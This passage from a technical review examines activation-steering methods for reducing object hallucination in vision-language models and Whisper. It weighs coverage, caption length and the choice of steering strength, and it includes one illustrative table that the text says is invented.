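A value of α has little meaning on its own, because vectors and hidden states differ in length. Reporting the length of αv as a share of the length of h is more informative. If v has length 3 and h has length 60, an α of 2 moves the state by 10% of its length. The *Nan-Shan* sweep covers shares from 5% to 50%.

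Even on this scale, strengths don't transfer reliably. For one text-model method in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), the recommended settings are 3 to 4 for Mistral-7B and 20 to 23 for Falcon-7B. A model can also fail suddenly as strength increases. In *Model vs. User* (2026), raising α from 3 to 5 while steering Llama-8B towards one value reduced coherence from 90.3 to 11.6. At an α of 4, coherence was 91.0 in one direction and 28.5 in the opposite direction.

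A stronger edit doesn't always produce more of the intended effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that as edits to text models got stronger, the expression of a trait rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

A sweep on held-out data avoids most of these problems:

1. Set aside photographs that played no part in building the vector and will play no part in the final test.
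2. Find a promising layer with a coarse scan, then try finer steps of α there. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) uses this order and discards any setting where the model completes fewer than 80% of its tasks.
3. At each strength, record hallucination, coverage, repetition and the share of answers in the right format.
4. Fix limits on the side effects in advance, and choose a strength within them.
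5. Run the final test once, with that strength.

The following numbers are invented:

| α | CHAIR_S | Coverage | Valid yes/no answers | Captions with repeated phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 78% | 100% | 1% |
| 1.0 | 36% | 77% | 99% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 70% | 97% | 6% |
| 2.0 | 12% | 41% | 62% | 35% |

Choosing α by CHAIR_S alone would give 2.0, a strength at which the model is breaking down. If coverage may fall by at most 2 points and at least 98% of answers must be valid, the best α is 1.0. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* reports the same trade-off in real models, where raising the strength to 3.5 lowered hallucination in all three models tested but also reduced coverage.

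There are other reasonable rules for choosing the strength. *Model vs. User* takes the smallest strength with a statistically significant effect. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses a binary search to find the strength at which coherence reaches a target, to compare methods at equal coherence. The search halves the range at each step, so it narrows 0–10 down to 0.01 in about ten steps, but it works only if coherence falls steadily as strength rises.

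Average length is a poor check for repetition. ROT's captions have an average length of 85.1, against 82.7 for the original ones, but one of its example captions mentions three times that a skateboarder is doing a trick and three times that he or his board is in the air. A program can detect such repetition by counting repeated sequences of four or five words.

Small differences in score between neighbouring strengths are usually hard to distinguish from sampling noise. With 500 captions and a CHAIR_S of 40%, the standard error is about 2.2 points. This matters for Prefill-Time Intervention, because Zhang and colleagues chose the strengths for keys and values by grid search and marked the settings used for the main results in their grids of CHAIR scores. If they computed those grids on the same photographs as the final test, the main results are somewhat optimistic.

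In the grids, stronger edits to the values reduced hallucination the most, but setting both the key and value strengths to their maximum lowered F1 and made captions much shorter.

### Questions where the same intervention helps or harms

Using the same edit strength for every question may also be a mistake. In the second half of their study, Zhou and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of competing claims, such as "the bus is yellow" and "the bus is red". They scored each claim by the log-odds of "yes", then replaced the hidden states of the image patches with an average and scored it again. Subtracting the second score from the first is meant to remove preferences that don't depend on the image, much as contrastive decoding does.

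Suppose the bus is yellow, but the model scores "yellow" 0.10 below "red". With the image states averaged out, it scores "yellow" 0.25 below "red". Subtracting the second difference from the first gives −0.10 − (−0.25) = 0.15, so "yellow" now scores higher. But if "yellow" is ahead by 0.10 with the original image states and by 0.25 with them averaged out, the subtraction gives −0.15 and turns a right answer into a wrong one, because the preference that remained without the image was correct.

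The table shows changes in accuracy on AMBER's attribute pairs, in percentage points:

| Model | Subtraction, misleading pairs | Subtraction, all pairs | Selective subtraction, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +13.4 | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +7.7 | −4.9 | +1.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | +17.8 | −0.3 | +1.7 |

Misleading pairs are those where the preference without the image favours the wrong claim. Subtraction can't reduce accuracy on these pairs, because it always moves their scores in the right direction. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtraction corrected about 70 of 521 misleading pairs but caused a net loss of about 80 correct answers among the other 1,857 pairs.

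Results were worse for relations. On 94 pairs about whether two objects touch, accuracy fell by 5.3 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a drop that could be due to chance, and by 16.0 points for the 13B version.

The selective version subtracts all or part of the second score only for types of question where results on other photographs support it. Otherwise, it keeps the original answer. The gains are small but statistically significant for all three models, and apply mainly to yes/no claims about attributes, where the type of question is known in advance. A caption mixes objects, colours and relations in one answer, so a similar rule would have to work word by word.

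Zhou and colleagues also tested how well a tuned correction transfers. They adjusted the final word scores using scores from an intermediate layer, and chose the layer and strength on calibration data for POPE's adversarial split. Accuracy on that split rose by 3.3 to 7.1 points in three models. With the same settings, accuracy on the random split changed by between −0.3 and +0.8 points, and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 9.9 points on MME.

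## Checking whether the model errs less or only says less

A model can lower its CHAIR scores by correcting its mistakes or by describing less of the image, and a steering vector can cause either. Zhang and colleagues studied this problem most directly in their work on entangled steering. They tested VTI and Nullu on the same photographs and developed an alternative called MESA.

### Ending the caption early or changing its words

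A model ends its answer by picking a special end-of-text token, which competes with ordinary words at every step. The end-of-text margin measures how close the model is to stopping:

margin = highest score of any other token − score of the end-of-text token

With greedy decoding, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so the caption ends once the margin between the best next word and the end-of-text token drops below zero. Suppose that after "A kitchen with a refrigerator, an oven and a sink." the best next word is "A", with a score of 12.0, and the end-of-text token scores 10.8. The margin is 1.2, so the model continues, and its next sentence describes a wooden chair that isn't there. An edit that reduces the margin by 1.5 brings it to -0.3 and ends the caption after "sink". This removes the chair without improving how well the model recognises the kitchen, and it also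 removes a real bowl that the longer caption would have mentioned.

VTI adds fixed vectors to the hidden states of the vision encoder and the language model. Zhang and colleagues fed the same captions to LLaVA-1.5 with and without VTI, so the preceding words were identical in both runs. VTI lowered the margin throughout the caption. The captions the model generated also became shorter as the steering strength increased.

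Nullu, which deletes directions from the model's weights, kept captions about as long as before but changed their vocabulary. In ordinary text, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law). With Nullu, frequency fell less steeply with rank because the model used common tokens less and rare ones more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this could make captions over-specific and more prone to hallucination, but they don't test that link. Rarer nouns may also be missing from CHAIR's list, so both real and invented objects could go uncounted.

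They explain these side effects by describing a steering vector as the sum of a part related to hallucination and a part related to everything else, including when to stop. They attribute the second part to random noise or masking in the images used to build the contrast pairs. This explanation fits VTI's visual vectors. But VTI's textual vectors and Nullu's directions come from pairs of captions for an unchanged image, so differences between the captions seem a more likely cause for these.

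### Hallucination, coverage and length together

These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 on 1,000 COCO photographs:

| Version | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | Coverage (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48.8 | 13.4 | 77.7 | 98.7 |
| VTI | 40.7 | 12.0 | 75.1 | 80.3 |
| Nullu | 44.8 | 13.0 | 75.1 | 97.8 |
| MESA | 31.0 | 8.6 | 75.8 | 93.5 |

VTI made captions 19% shorter and reduced coverage by 2.6 points. Nullu also reduced coverage by 2.6 points but made captions only 1% shorter, so checking length alone would miss that loss.

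Without an edit, coverage on AMBER was 50.9%, and 36.4% of responses contained a hallucination. VTI lowered these figures to 47.6% and 28.1%, Nullu to 48.2% and 30.5%, and MESA to 50.4% and 27.4%. VAF, which strengthens attention to the image, had the same hallucination rate as VTI but only 33.0% coverage.

MESA's developers ran all of these baselines, and they had more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. Their AMBER baseline also looks weak, with a CHAIR score of 10.6% for unedited LLaVA-1.5. Lee (2026) measured 7.5% in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, so MESA's score of 6.4% may be a smaller improvement than it appears.

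VTI did better on Qwen-VL. Captions became 15% shorter, but coverage of real objects fell only from 72.7 to 72.3%, while the share of mentioned objects that were invented (CHAIR_I) fell from 14.3 to 9.3%. This looks much more like a real correction.

### How much shortening alone would achieve

A simple calculation gives a first estimate for LLaVA-1.5. Suppose that each object mention is invented independently with a probability of 0.134, the unedited CHAIR_I, and that the number of mentions n is proportional to length. Then

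CHAIR_S = 1 − (1 − 0.134)ⁿ

1. The unedited CHAIR_S of 48.8% implies that n is 4.65.
2. VTI's captions are 80.3/98.7 = 0.814 times as long, so n falls to 3.79.
3. CHAIR_S is then 1 − 0.866^3.79, or about 42%.

VTI's measured score was 40.7%. The remaining gap of 1.3 points is smaller than the standard error of about 1.6 points for 1,000 captions. For MESA, the same calculation gives 47%, far above the measured 31%.

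The value 0.134 does not affect the result, because the last step is equivalent to 1 − 0.512^0.814, which depends only on the original CHAIR_S and the change in length. But both assumptions are doubtful.

Lee found that 57 to 65% of object mentions repeat a kind of object that the caption has already named, so mentions are not independent. Invented objects also cluster in the same captions. In Lee's results, unedited LLaVA-1.5 named 3.2 kinds of object per caption, of which 26.4% were invented, or about 0.84 per caption. Only 47.2% of captions had any, so those captions averaged about 1.8 invented kinds.

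Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) found in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* that invented objects become more frequent towards the end of a caption. Cutting off the end therefore removes a larger share of the invented objects than of the real ones, which lowers CHAIR_I too, so VTI's drop from 13.4 to 12.0% could come from shorter captions rather than real correction.

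Zheng and colleagues argue that hallucinations arise when a model runs out of objects it recognises and fills out the description with likely ones, not from length itself. Hallucinations came earlier when they cropped photographs to about a third of their area or put two sentences of description in the prompt. If so, the right place to stop depends on the photograph, and lowering the margin by the same amount for every photograph will end some captions too early and others too late.

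Lee measured the effect of early stopping directly by adding a constant b to the unedited model's end-of-text score. With greedy decoding, this cuts the normal caption at the first point where the margin is b or less, so one ordinary run is enough to work out the captions for every positive b. In the kitchen example, any b between 1.2 and the smallest earlier margin removes the chair.

| Unedited LLaVA-1.5 | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | Coverage (%) | Words |
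|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ending | 47.2 | 14.4 | 80.5 | 89.7 |
| Earlier ending | 34.6 | 10.6 | 76.4 | 66.5 |
| Still earlier ending | 20.0 | 6.8 | 66.2 | 49.2 |

For the second row, the simple formula predicts a CHAIR_S of 37.7%, so if anything it underestimates what shortening can do.

These figures also allow a rough comparison at equal coverage. Between the first two rows, coverage fell by 4.1 points, CHAIR_S by 27% and CHAIR_I by 26%. Scaling those reductions to the coverage that each method lost in Zhang and colleagues' test gives:

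| Method | CHAIR_S, measured | CHAIR_S, early ending | CHAIR_I, measured | CHAIR_I, early ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTI | 40.7 | about 41 | 12.0 | about 11 |
| Nullu | 44.8 | about 41 | 13.0 | about 11 |
| MESA | 31.0 | about 43 | 8.6 | about 12 |

By this estimate, VTI did no better on LLaVA-1.5 than an unedited model that stops sooner, and Nullu did somewhat worse. The estimate assumes a straight line between two points and combines results from different photographs, so gaps of a point or two mean little. MESA's advantage is too large to explain this way, because its scores are below those in Lee's second row even though coverage fell more than twice as much there.

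### Other tests of VTI

Four groups have now published results for VTI on LLaVA-1.5:

| Test | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | Coverage (%) | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 51.0 → 35.8 | 15.2 → 11.1 | 75.2 → 76.8 | −8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 48.8 → 40.7 | 13.4 → 12.0 | 77.7 → 75.1 | −19% |
| Alvi and colleagues | 53.0 → 36.0 | 15.3 → 15.6 | – | −19% |
| Ma and colleagues | 51.4 → 48.8 | 14.7 → 13.9 | 79.4 → 78.4 | −4% |

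The first row comes from VTI's developers and is the only one in which coverage rose. The other three come from developers of competing methods. Liu and colleagues used beam search, which compares several candidate captions, while the others used greedy decoding. The steering strengths may also have differed.

In the third test, from *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026), the share of captions with an invented object (CHAIR_S) fell by a third, but the share of object mentions that were invented rose slightly. Alvi and colleagues conclude that a model can get a low CHAIR_S by describing less.

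In *Beyond Visual Enhancement* (Ma, Li et al., 2026), VTI with beam search lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 55.2 to 48.8% but its coverage only from 80.3 to 79.6%, so the decoding method probably explains part of the disagreement. On Qwen3.5-9B, a much newer model, VTI made greedy captions 59% longer, yet coverage fell from 74.1 to 69.2%. VTI therefore doesn't always make the model stop early, and longer captions can still leave out more of the image.

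### How MESA tries to isolate hallucination

MESA learns a small change to the image tokens that makes the model hallucinate while disturbing its other behaviour as little as possible. The steering vector then points away from that change. The procedure has five steps:

1. Degrade each training image in several ways, such as adding noise, masking patches, blurring it or shuffling it like a jigsaw. Record the model's word probabilities for the original image, each degraded version and the text alone.
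2. Train a two-layer network that takes the image tokens and outputs a change δ for each one, with every number in δ limited to between −1 and 1. The model's own weights stay frozen.
3. Use one loss to make the model's output with δ resemble its output for the degraded inputs.
4. Use a second loss to keep the rest of the output close to the original.
5. At every layer, subtract the hidden states with δ from those without it, and take the first principal component over many images. During an answer, add α times this direction to the states of the generated tokens.

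The two losses are

L_hall = Σ wₖ KL(P_δ ‖ Pₖ) and L_preserve = KL(P_δ ‖ P_original)

where P_δ is the set of word probabilities with δ, Pₖ is the set for the k-th degraded input, and KL is the divergence between two sets of probabilities. The weights wₖ are larger for degradations that change the output more. L_hall uses the 50 most probable words. L_preserve leaves out the top five, which hold about 85% of the probability, and constrains words further down. In the kitchen example, δ can therefore move "chair" above "bowl" without much change to less likely words.

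It isn't obvious why MESA's training objective should protect caption length. Zhang and colleagues record probabilities only for the first word of each response, which in a caption is often "The". Neither loss covers the end of a caption, where the model either stops or continues. They found that MESA left the end-of-text margin and word frequencies close to those of the unedited model, but the objective does not guarantee this.

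They also trained δ with each loss separately:

| Training | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | Coverage (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 48.8 | 13.4 | 77.7 | 98.7 |
| L_preserve only | 41.6 | 11.2 | 75.6 | 93.8 |
| L_hall only | 46.4 | 12.2 | 79.3 | 104.4 |
| Both | 31.0 | 8.6 | 75.8 | 93.5 |

The combination works far better than either loss alone, but the second row, for L_preserve alone, is strange. L_preserve is at its minimum when δ is zero, so training on it alone should produce a direction with little information about hallucination, yet this direction lowered CHAIR_S by seven points. The labels of the two middle rows may be swapped, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' description better. If they aren't, almost any direction may lower CHAIR_S a little, and a test with a random vector of the same length could check this.

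The choice of degradations also mattered. A simpler set gave a CHAIR_S of 41.4%, and a larger one gave 39.2%. The larger set also produced the longest captions, at 106.4, with the same coverage as the final version.

As Zhang and colleagues increased the steering strength α, hallucination kept falling and caption length stayed fairly stable. However, they report a significant drop in coverage at an α of 1.6, so they chose 1.4, which leaves little room for stronger steering. Checking caption length alone could miss this loss of coverage.

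MESA had larger side effects when the model sampled its words at random. Across five sampling methods, captions became about 9 to 10% shorter and coverage fell by 0.9 to 4.2 points. Coverage fell most with temperature sampling, where MESA reduced CHAIR_S by 30% and CHAIR_I by 38%. Lee's method of ending captions early reduced them by 27% and 26%, with almost the same loss of coverage. MESA still did better on CHAIR_I, but stopping early could have provided most of its improvement in CHAIR_S.

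### Fair comparisons

*Less is More* (2024), which trains models to stop at a better point, already checked for this problem by comparing its method with plain truncation and a length penalty. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) compared steered and original captions after cutting both to their first 64 tokens. The steered captions still had a much lower CHAIR_S on all four models, and an F1 score at least as high.

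Truncating captions at the same token limit helps, but their lengths can still differ. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) describes an intervention that shortened captions from 61.1 to 29.6 words and lowered coverage from 78% to 70%. Even with a shared token limit, its captions were still shorter than the original captions.

Matching caption length isn't enough to show that a model errs less either, because the model may name fewer objects in the same number of words. Lee tested four versions of LLaVA-1.5 that developers had trained on preferred and rejected answers. Three of them lost 12 to 15 points of coverage, and one of these three wrote slightly longer captions than the original model but named only 2.2 kinds of object per caption instead of 3.2. Cutting the original model's captions short to match the length of these three versions' captions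 reproduced at most 22% of their improvement in CHAIR_I, while cutting them to match coverage reproduced 58 to 86%. The fourth version improved too little for a reliable estimate. These models were trained rather than steered, but the same comparison works for any edit.

Many papers set a minimum coverage, and the exact limit matters. *Adaptive Residual-Update Steering for Low-Overhead Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) considers only settings that keep at least 95% of the original coverage, and reports average reductions of 33% in CHAIR_S and 29% in CHAIR_I. For Lee's unedited model, that limit would be 76.5% coverage, and early stopping alone reduced the two scores by 27% and 26% at almost exactly that level. A method could therefore meet the limit even if most of its improvement came from saying less.

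Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested six methods on three models and found that lower hallucination usually came with lower coverage. On LLaVA-1.5, CEI, one of the two methods that edit internal activations, lowered CHAIR_S from 46.6% to 31.0% but also lowered coverage from 79.6% to 68.6%. Interpolating linearly between Lee's two results for stopping early gives a CHAIR_S of about 23% at that coverage, so CEI probably did worse than stopping early.

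The other, AFTER, made captions on the same model about 10% longer but lowered coverage to 76.5%. On AMBER, it raised coverage from 48.7% to 51.4% and slightly reduced hallucination. But AFTER uses AMBER to select its attention heads and train part of its edit, so this result needs confirmation on other images.

Early stopping can't easily explain why an edit lowers hallucination if the edit also raises coverage. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* reports two such cases on COCO. In each, both CHAIR scores fell while coverage rose, by 1.7 points for LLaVA-1.5 with random sampling and by 1.8 points for a Qwen model with greedy decoding. But the same method lowered coverage by 1.6 points for LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding.

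## Keeping objects, attributes, counts and relations intact

Averaging the corrections that different errors need dilutes them and can cancel parts of them completely. Suppose one category of images needs the displacement (1, 2) and another, equally common, needs (1, −2). Their mean is (1, 0), which keeps the part they share but loses the part specific to each category.

The resulting correction moves each state only slightly closer to its target, reducing the distance from √5, or about 2.24, to 2. A larger strength doesn't help, since an α of 3 increases the distance to 2.83.

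Errors about attributes, counts and positions often go in opposite directions. A caption that calls a white refrigerator black needs a shift towards white, while one that calls a black refrigerator white needs the opposite shift. Counts have the same problem when one caption gives too many bowls and another too few. If the contrast pairs contain equal numbers of opposite errors, their average will contain almost no information about colour or number.

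### Mean vectors compared with input-specific ones

Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, tested how much averaging loses on POPE. They gave LLaVA-1.5 each question twice, once followed by the right answer and once by the wrong one, and subtracted the hidden states at the last token in layer 14. This gives one vector per question, which they compared with the mean of all the vectors and with a random vector as long as the question's own. They also trained a small network to predict the vector when the answer is unknown. Accuracy, in percent, was:

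| POPE split | No edit | Random vector | Mean vector | Predicted vector | Vector from the known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 87.7 | 89.9 |
| Popular | 80.2 | 80.1 | 78.4 | 83.8 | 88.3 |
| Adversarial | 77.0 | 71.2 | 76.2 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

The mean vector lowered accuracy on every split. It did slightly worse than the random vector on two splits and much better on the adversarial one. If the test set is a fifth of POPE, each split has about 600 questions and one percentage point is about six answers, so the small drops may be noise, but the mean vector clearly didn't help.

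Parekh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of objects in the questions. A simpler reason is also that half of POPE's right answers are "yes" and half are "no", so half the vectors point roughly from "no" to "yes" and the other half point the opposite way. Averaging them cancels most of what matters for the answer, which makes this test close to a worst case for a mean shift. ICT's mean differences, computed from clean and noisy photographs, did raise accuracy on POPE.

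The paper's F1 scores add no information beyond accuracy. They all equal 2A/(1 + A), where A is the accuracy, which is the result of treating every question as a positive example. On a balanced test, a model with 84.1% accuracy can't have an F1 above about 86.3%, but the paper reports 91.4%. Readers therefore can't tell whether the predicted vectors made the model answer "yes" more often.

A safety experiment in the same paper shows the dilution more clearly. Some of its requests are harmful, while others ask for legal, financial or health advice, where the model should refer the user to an expert. A mean vector from refusal examples alone lowered the average unsafe score from 0.276 to 0.089. When the mean also included examples of referring users to experts, the score fell only to 0.161. The predicted vectors lowered it to 0.082 and also made the model refer users to experts more often than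 either mean did.

### Predicting a vector or looking one up

The network that Parekh and colleagues use is tiny. It takes the hidden state h at the end of the question, compresses it from 4,096 numbers to 100, and expands it again into a predicted vector g(h). In its basic form, training minimises the average of

‖z − g(h)‖²

where z is the vector from the right and wrong answers. If g had to give the same output for every question, the best output would be the mean of all the z, so a mean shift is the simplest case of this method. The network has about 820,000 weights and trains in around a minute. While the model answers, it adds αg(h) to the hidden state of every new token at layer 14.

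To predict the right vector for a POPE question, the network has to determine whether the object is in the photograph. This makes it close to a truthfulness probe trained on POPE's own answers, and that training could explain much of its average gain of 3.1 points. POPE's splits also share their photographs, so the training data included some of the test photographs unless the researchers divided the data by photograph.

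The results on captions are more modest. The columns for the two CHAIR scores appear to be swapped. If so, CHAIR_S fell from 52.8 to 51.8%, a difference of five captions, and CHAIR_I fell from 17.3 to 16.1%. Coverage rose from 71.2 to 73.5% with almost no change in length, so the model was not saying less.

Another option is to store several vectors and choose among them. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, do this in four steps:

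1. Sort questions from AMBER and SEED, a multiple-choice test, into four clusters by meaning.
2. Run the model on each photograph and question with the right answer and then with a wrong one, and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
3. Average the differences within each cluster and use principal component analysis to reduce noise. Store the resulting vector with a key, which is the average text embedding of the cluster's questions.
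4. For a new question, find the key with the highest cosine similarity to the question's embedding, and add that cluster's vector to the heads where it is largest.

They also add a visual vector, which is the same for every question. They compute it by comparing two pairs of inputs. One pairs a clean photograph with a sentence that names objects in it, and the other pairs a noisy copy of the photograph with a sentence that names absent objects.

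Yin and colleagues justified using several vectors by plotting the differences with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a flat map. The four clusters occupied separate regions, which suggests that the direction from a wrong answer to a right one depends on the subject. However, SEED's questions are multiple-choice and AMBER's are yes/no, so the clusters may partly reflect the format of the answers.

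The method lowered CHAIR_S for LLaVA-1.5 from 51.0% to 30.8%. Removing the visual vector raised it to 34.2%, and removing the cluster vectors raised it to 42.4%. Yin and colleagues don't report coverage for these captions, so some of the improvement may come from shorter descriptions.

The lookup depends only on the text of the question, so "What colour is the apple?" retrieves the same vector whether the apple is red or black. The database can separate questions about colour from questions about position, but each cluster's vector is still a mean, so opposite errors within a cluster can still cancel.

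### Taking the correction from the image

DARES, the method in *Tell Models Where to Deviate*, builds a new vector for every token and layer from the patches the model is attending to. For each attention head, it averages the patches' value vectors, weighted by attention. Suppose the patch with the bowl has the value (1, 3) and the patch with the counter has (2, 0). If 80% of the attention to the image is on the bowl, the average is

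0.8 × (1, 3) + 0.2 × (2, 0) = (1.2, 2.4)

If 80% is on the counter, it is (1.8, 0.6). DARES then combines the heads, giving more weight to those whose past attention differed more from the model's attention while it processed the instruction. For some models, it instead gives more weight to heads whose attention differed less, based on 100 calibration examples. Finally, it weakens the components of the vector whose sign is opposite to that of what the attention heads are already adding to the hidden state.

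This last step protects information the model already has right, but it may also protect an error. If the heads already add something that favours "chair", the step gives less weight to the part of the vector that opposes it.

The vectors contain information about objects. On t-SNE maps for layers 6, 14 and 22, vectors for four kinds of COCO object grouped by kind. This is to be expected, because DARES builds each vector from a weighted sum of image patches, and sums of patches that show dogs should resemble each other. The grouping doesn't show that this information is what reduces hallucination.

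Image-specific vectors can also make descriptions less complete. Adding the vectors at every token lowered LLaVA-1.5's coverage on AMBER from 50.9% to 17.4%. Weakening the disagreeing components brought coverage back to 28.2%, and a gate that edits only at some tokens brought it to 50.3%. With all three parts, 22.9% of responses contained a hallucination, compared with 33.2% for the unedited model. On Qwen2.5-VL, the full method still lowered coverage from 64.8% to 56.4%.

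A rather different approach relies on generated pictures like those behind the one-shot vector's reference point. In *Exposing Hallucinations to Suppress Them*, Shi, Yang and Liu (2025) compare a photograph with a picture drawn from the model's own caption, and use the difference to edit the hidden state K of each image token in an early layer:

K' = K + αf(I) − βf(I')

Here f(I) is the encoded photograph and f(I') is the encoded picture. Both strengths are 0.1, so the edit is a tenth of the difference between the two encodings.

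This difference includes more than the hallucination. The caption may not mention the refrigerator's colour or which side of the sink the microwave is on, so the text-to-image model has to invent these details. Subtracting the generated picture removes some of them along with any hallucinated chair, and adding the photograph reinforces the real details.

A test of the two terms suggests that the photograph matters for keeping real objects:

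| LLaVA-1.5 | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 53.0 | 14.0 | 81.0 |
| Photograph added | 51.4 | 14.2 | 80.6 |
| Picture subtracted | 46.4 | 12.0 | 76.6 |
| Both | 47.8 | 12.7 | 80.1 |

Subtracting the picture alone made many captions repetitive or limited to one object. With both terms, coverage was about a point lower than the unedited model's.

Shi and colleagues also applied the edit to captions that had no hallucination to begin with, a test most papers on steering leave out. Across four models, CHAIR didn't change and coverage changed by between −2 and +1 points. This is a useful check for side effects, but it covers only objects, and a caption could keep every object and still get a colour wrong.

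On LLaVA-NeXT, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 22.4% to 6.6%, but the captions also became 29% shorter and coverage fell from 64.4% to 60.2%. The paper's claim that these gains don't sacrifice length is therefore wrong for this model. The method is also slow because the model needs a draft caption and a generated picture before it can write its final description.

### Editing a few features at a time

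The numbers in a hidden state usually don't have separate meanings. A model seems to represent many more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and moving along one also changes others. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It turns a vector v into a much longer list of features z, most of which are zero, and then reconstructs v from that list:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc v − b))

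v̂ = W_decᵀ z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the K largest. Training makes the reconstruction v̂ as close to v as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent something recognisable, such as a cat or grass.

Suppose three features in a two-dimensional space have the directions (1, 0) for "apple", (0, 1) for "black" and (0.6, 0.8) for "strawberry". A state with 2 units of "apple" and 1 of "strawberry" has the vector (2.6, 0.8). Setting "strawberry" to zero gives (2, 0) and leaves "apple" unchanged. If "strawberry" is already zero for a photograph, this edit does nothing, whereas subtracting a fixed vector would still change its state.

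In *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5 called a black apple red while a feature for red strawberries was strongly active. When the researchers suppressed that feature or strengthened the apple features, the model answered "black". In a photograph of sheep, suppressing a weak dog feature stopped the model from reporting a dog. These examples are hand-picked, but they show corrections to single details that a general shift towards "true" could not easily make.

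The autoencoder in this study has about 65,000 features and works on the output of the vision encoder. Ten features were among the 20 strongest for every image and mostly reflected texture or areas of colour. The rest of the top 20 varied from image to image. Setting the strongest image-specific features to zero lowered accuracy on POPE's random split from 84.6% to 63.1%, while removing the ten constant features or a random set of weaker ones made almost no difference.

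Lyu and colleagues conclude that image-specific features are the main drivers of hallucination. The experiment shows only that the model needs these features to recognise objects. The random control is also weak, because the features outside the top 20 may have been close to zero already.

Nobody can inspect the features by hand for every photograph, so Contrastive Neuron Steering chooses them automatically. It compares the features z of the photograph with the features z' of a noisy copy:

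new features = z + λ(z − z')

The ten constant features stay unchanged, and λ is 1. Suppose "bowl" is 0.8 in the photograph and 0.3 in the noisy copy, while "chair" is 0.3 and 0.5. The new values are 1.3 for "bowl" and 0.1 for "chair". The formula comes from Leng and colleagues' contrastive decoding, but here it is applied to visual features instead of word scores. Because the calculation happens once, before the model begins its answer, it adds 14% to the running time, compared with 102% for contrastive decoding.

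The method assumes that noise weakens true features and strengthens false ones. In the black apple example, the strawberry feature dominated in the clean photograph. If noise weakened that feature, the formula would strengthen it.

LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on POPE rose from 80.6 to 83.9%, and CHAIR_S fell from 55.1 to 51.2%. AMBER showed small gains on both measures, with the share of responses containing a hallucination falling from 36.4 to 34.7% and coverage rising from 51.0 to 52.4%.

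### Dense and sparse steering in speech

A study of speech recognition compares sparse and ordinary steering directly. Whisper, a model that transcribes speech, often invents sentences when it receives only noise. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, tried two edits to the last layer of its audio encoder. The dense edit is a mean shift from recordings that cause hallucination to recordings that don't. For the sparse edit, they trained a linear classifier on the features of an autoencoder, took the ten features with the largest weights, and moved each one by five times its usual activation. The results for Whisper large-v3, in percent, were:

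| Measure | No edit | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-speech recordings accepted as speech | 86.9 | 82.4 | 29.0 |
| English word errors, clear recordings | 2.1 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| English word errors, harder recordings | 4.0 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Chinese character errors, FLEURS | 9.3 | 5.6 | 42.9 |
| Chinese character errors, AISHELL-1 | 10.5 | 14.2 | 39.3 |

The sparse edit reduced hallucination far more and damaged English transcriptions less, but it ruined the Chinese ones. Part of the damage comes from the autoencoder. When Aparin and colleagues passed the hidden states through it without changing any features, the error rate on Chinese averaged 19 to 21% across layers. They think this is because the autoencoder wasn't trained on Chinese speech.

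The same problem could affect images. Lyu and colleagues trained their autoencoder on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with one category label each. The autoencoder's features may represent objects well but not the positions of several objects in a crowded room. Reporting the results with the autoencoder in place but no features changed would show how much detail it loses.

The sparse edit for Whisper is also closer to a mean shift than it looks. The autoencoder reconstructs the state as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, so moving ten features by fixed amounts adds the same dense vector to every state, apart from the reconstruction error. The advantage must come mainly from a better choice of direction and strength, because the edit doesn't adapt to each recording as Contrastive Neuron Steering does to each photograph.

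The hallucination rate in this study also needs careful interpretation, because it counts recordings that pass Whisper's own speech filter, regardless of what the model transcribes. A sparse edit to the first layer of the smaller Whisper model lowered the rate to 0.9%, but it also broke the model, raising the English word error rate above 110%.

### Separating a word's meaning from its reliability

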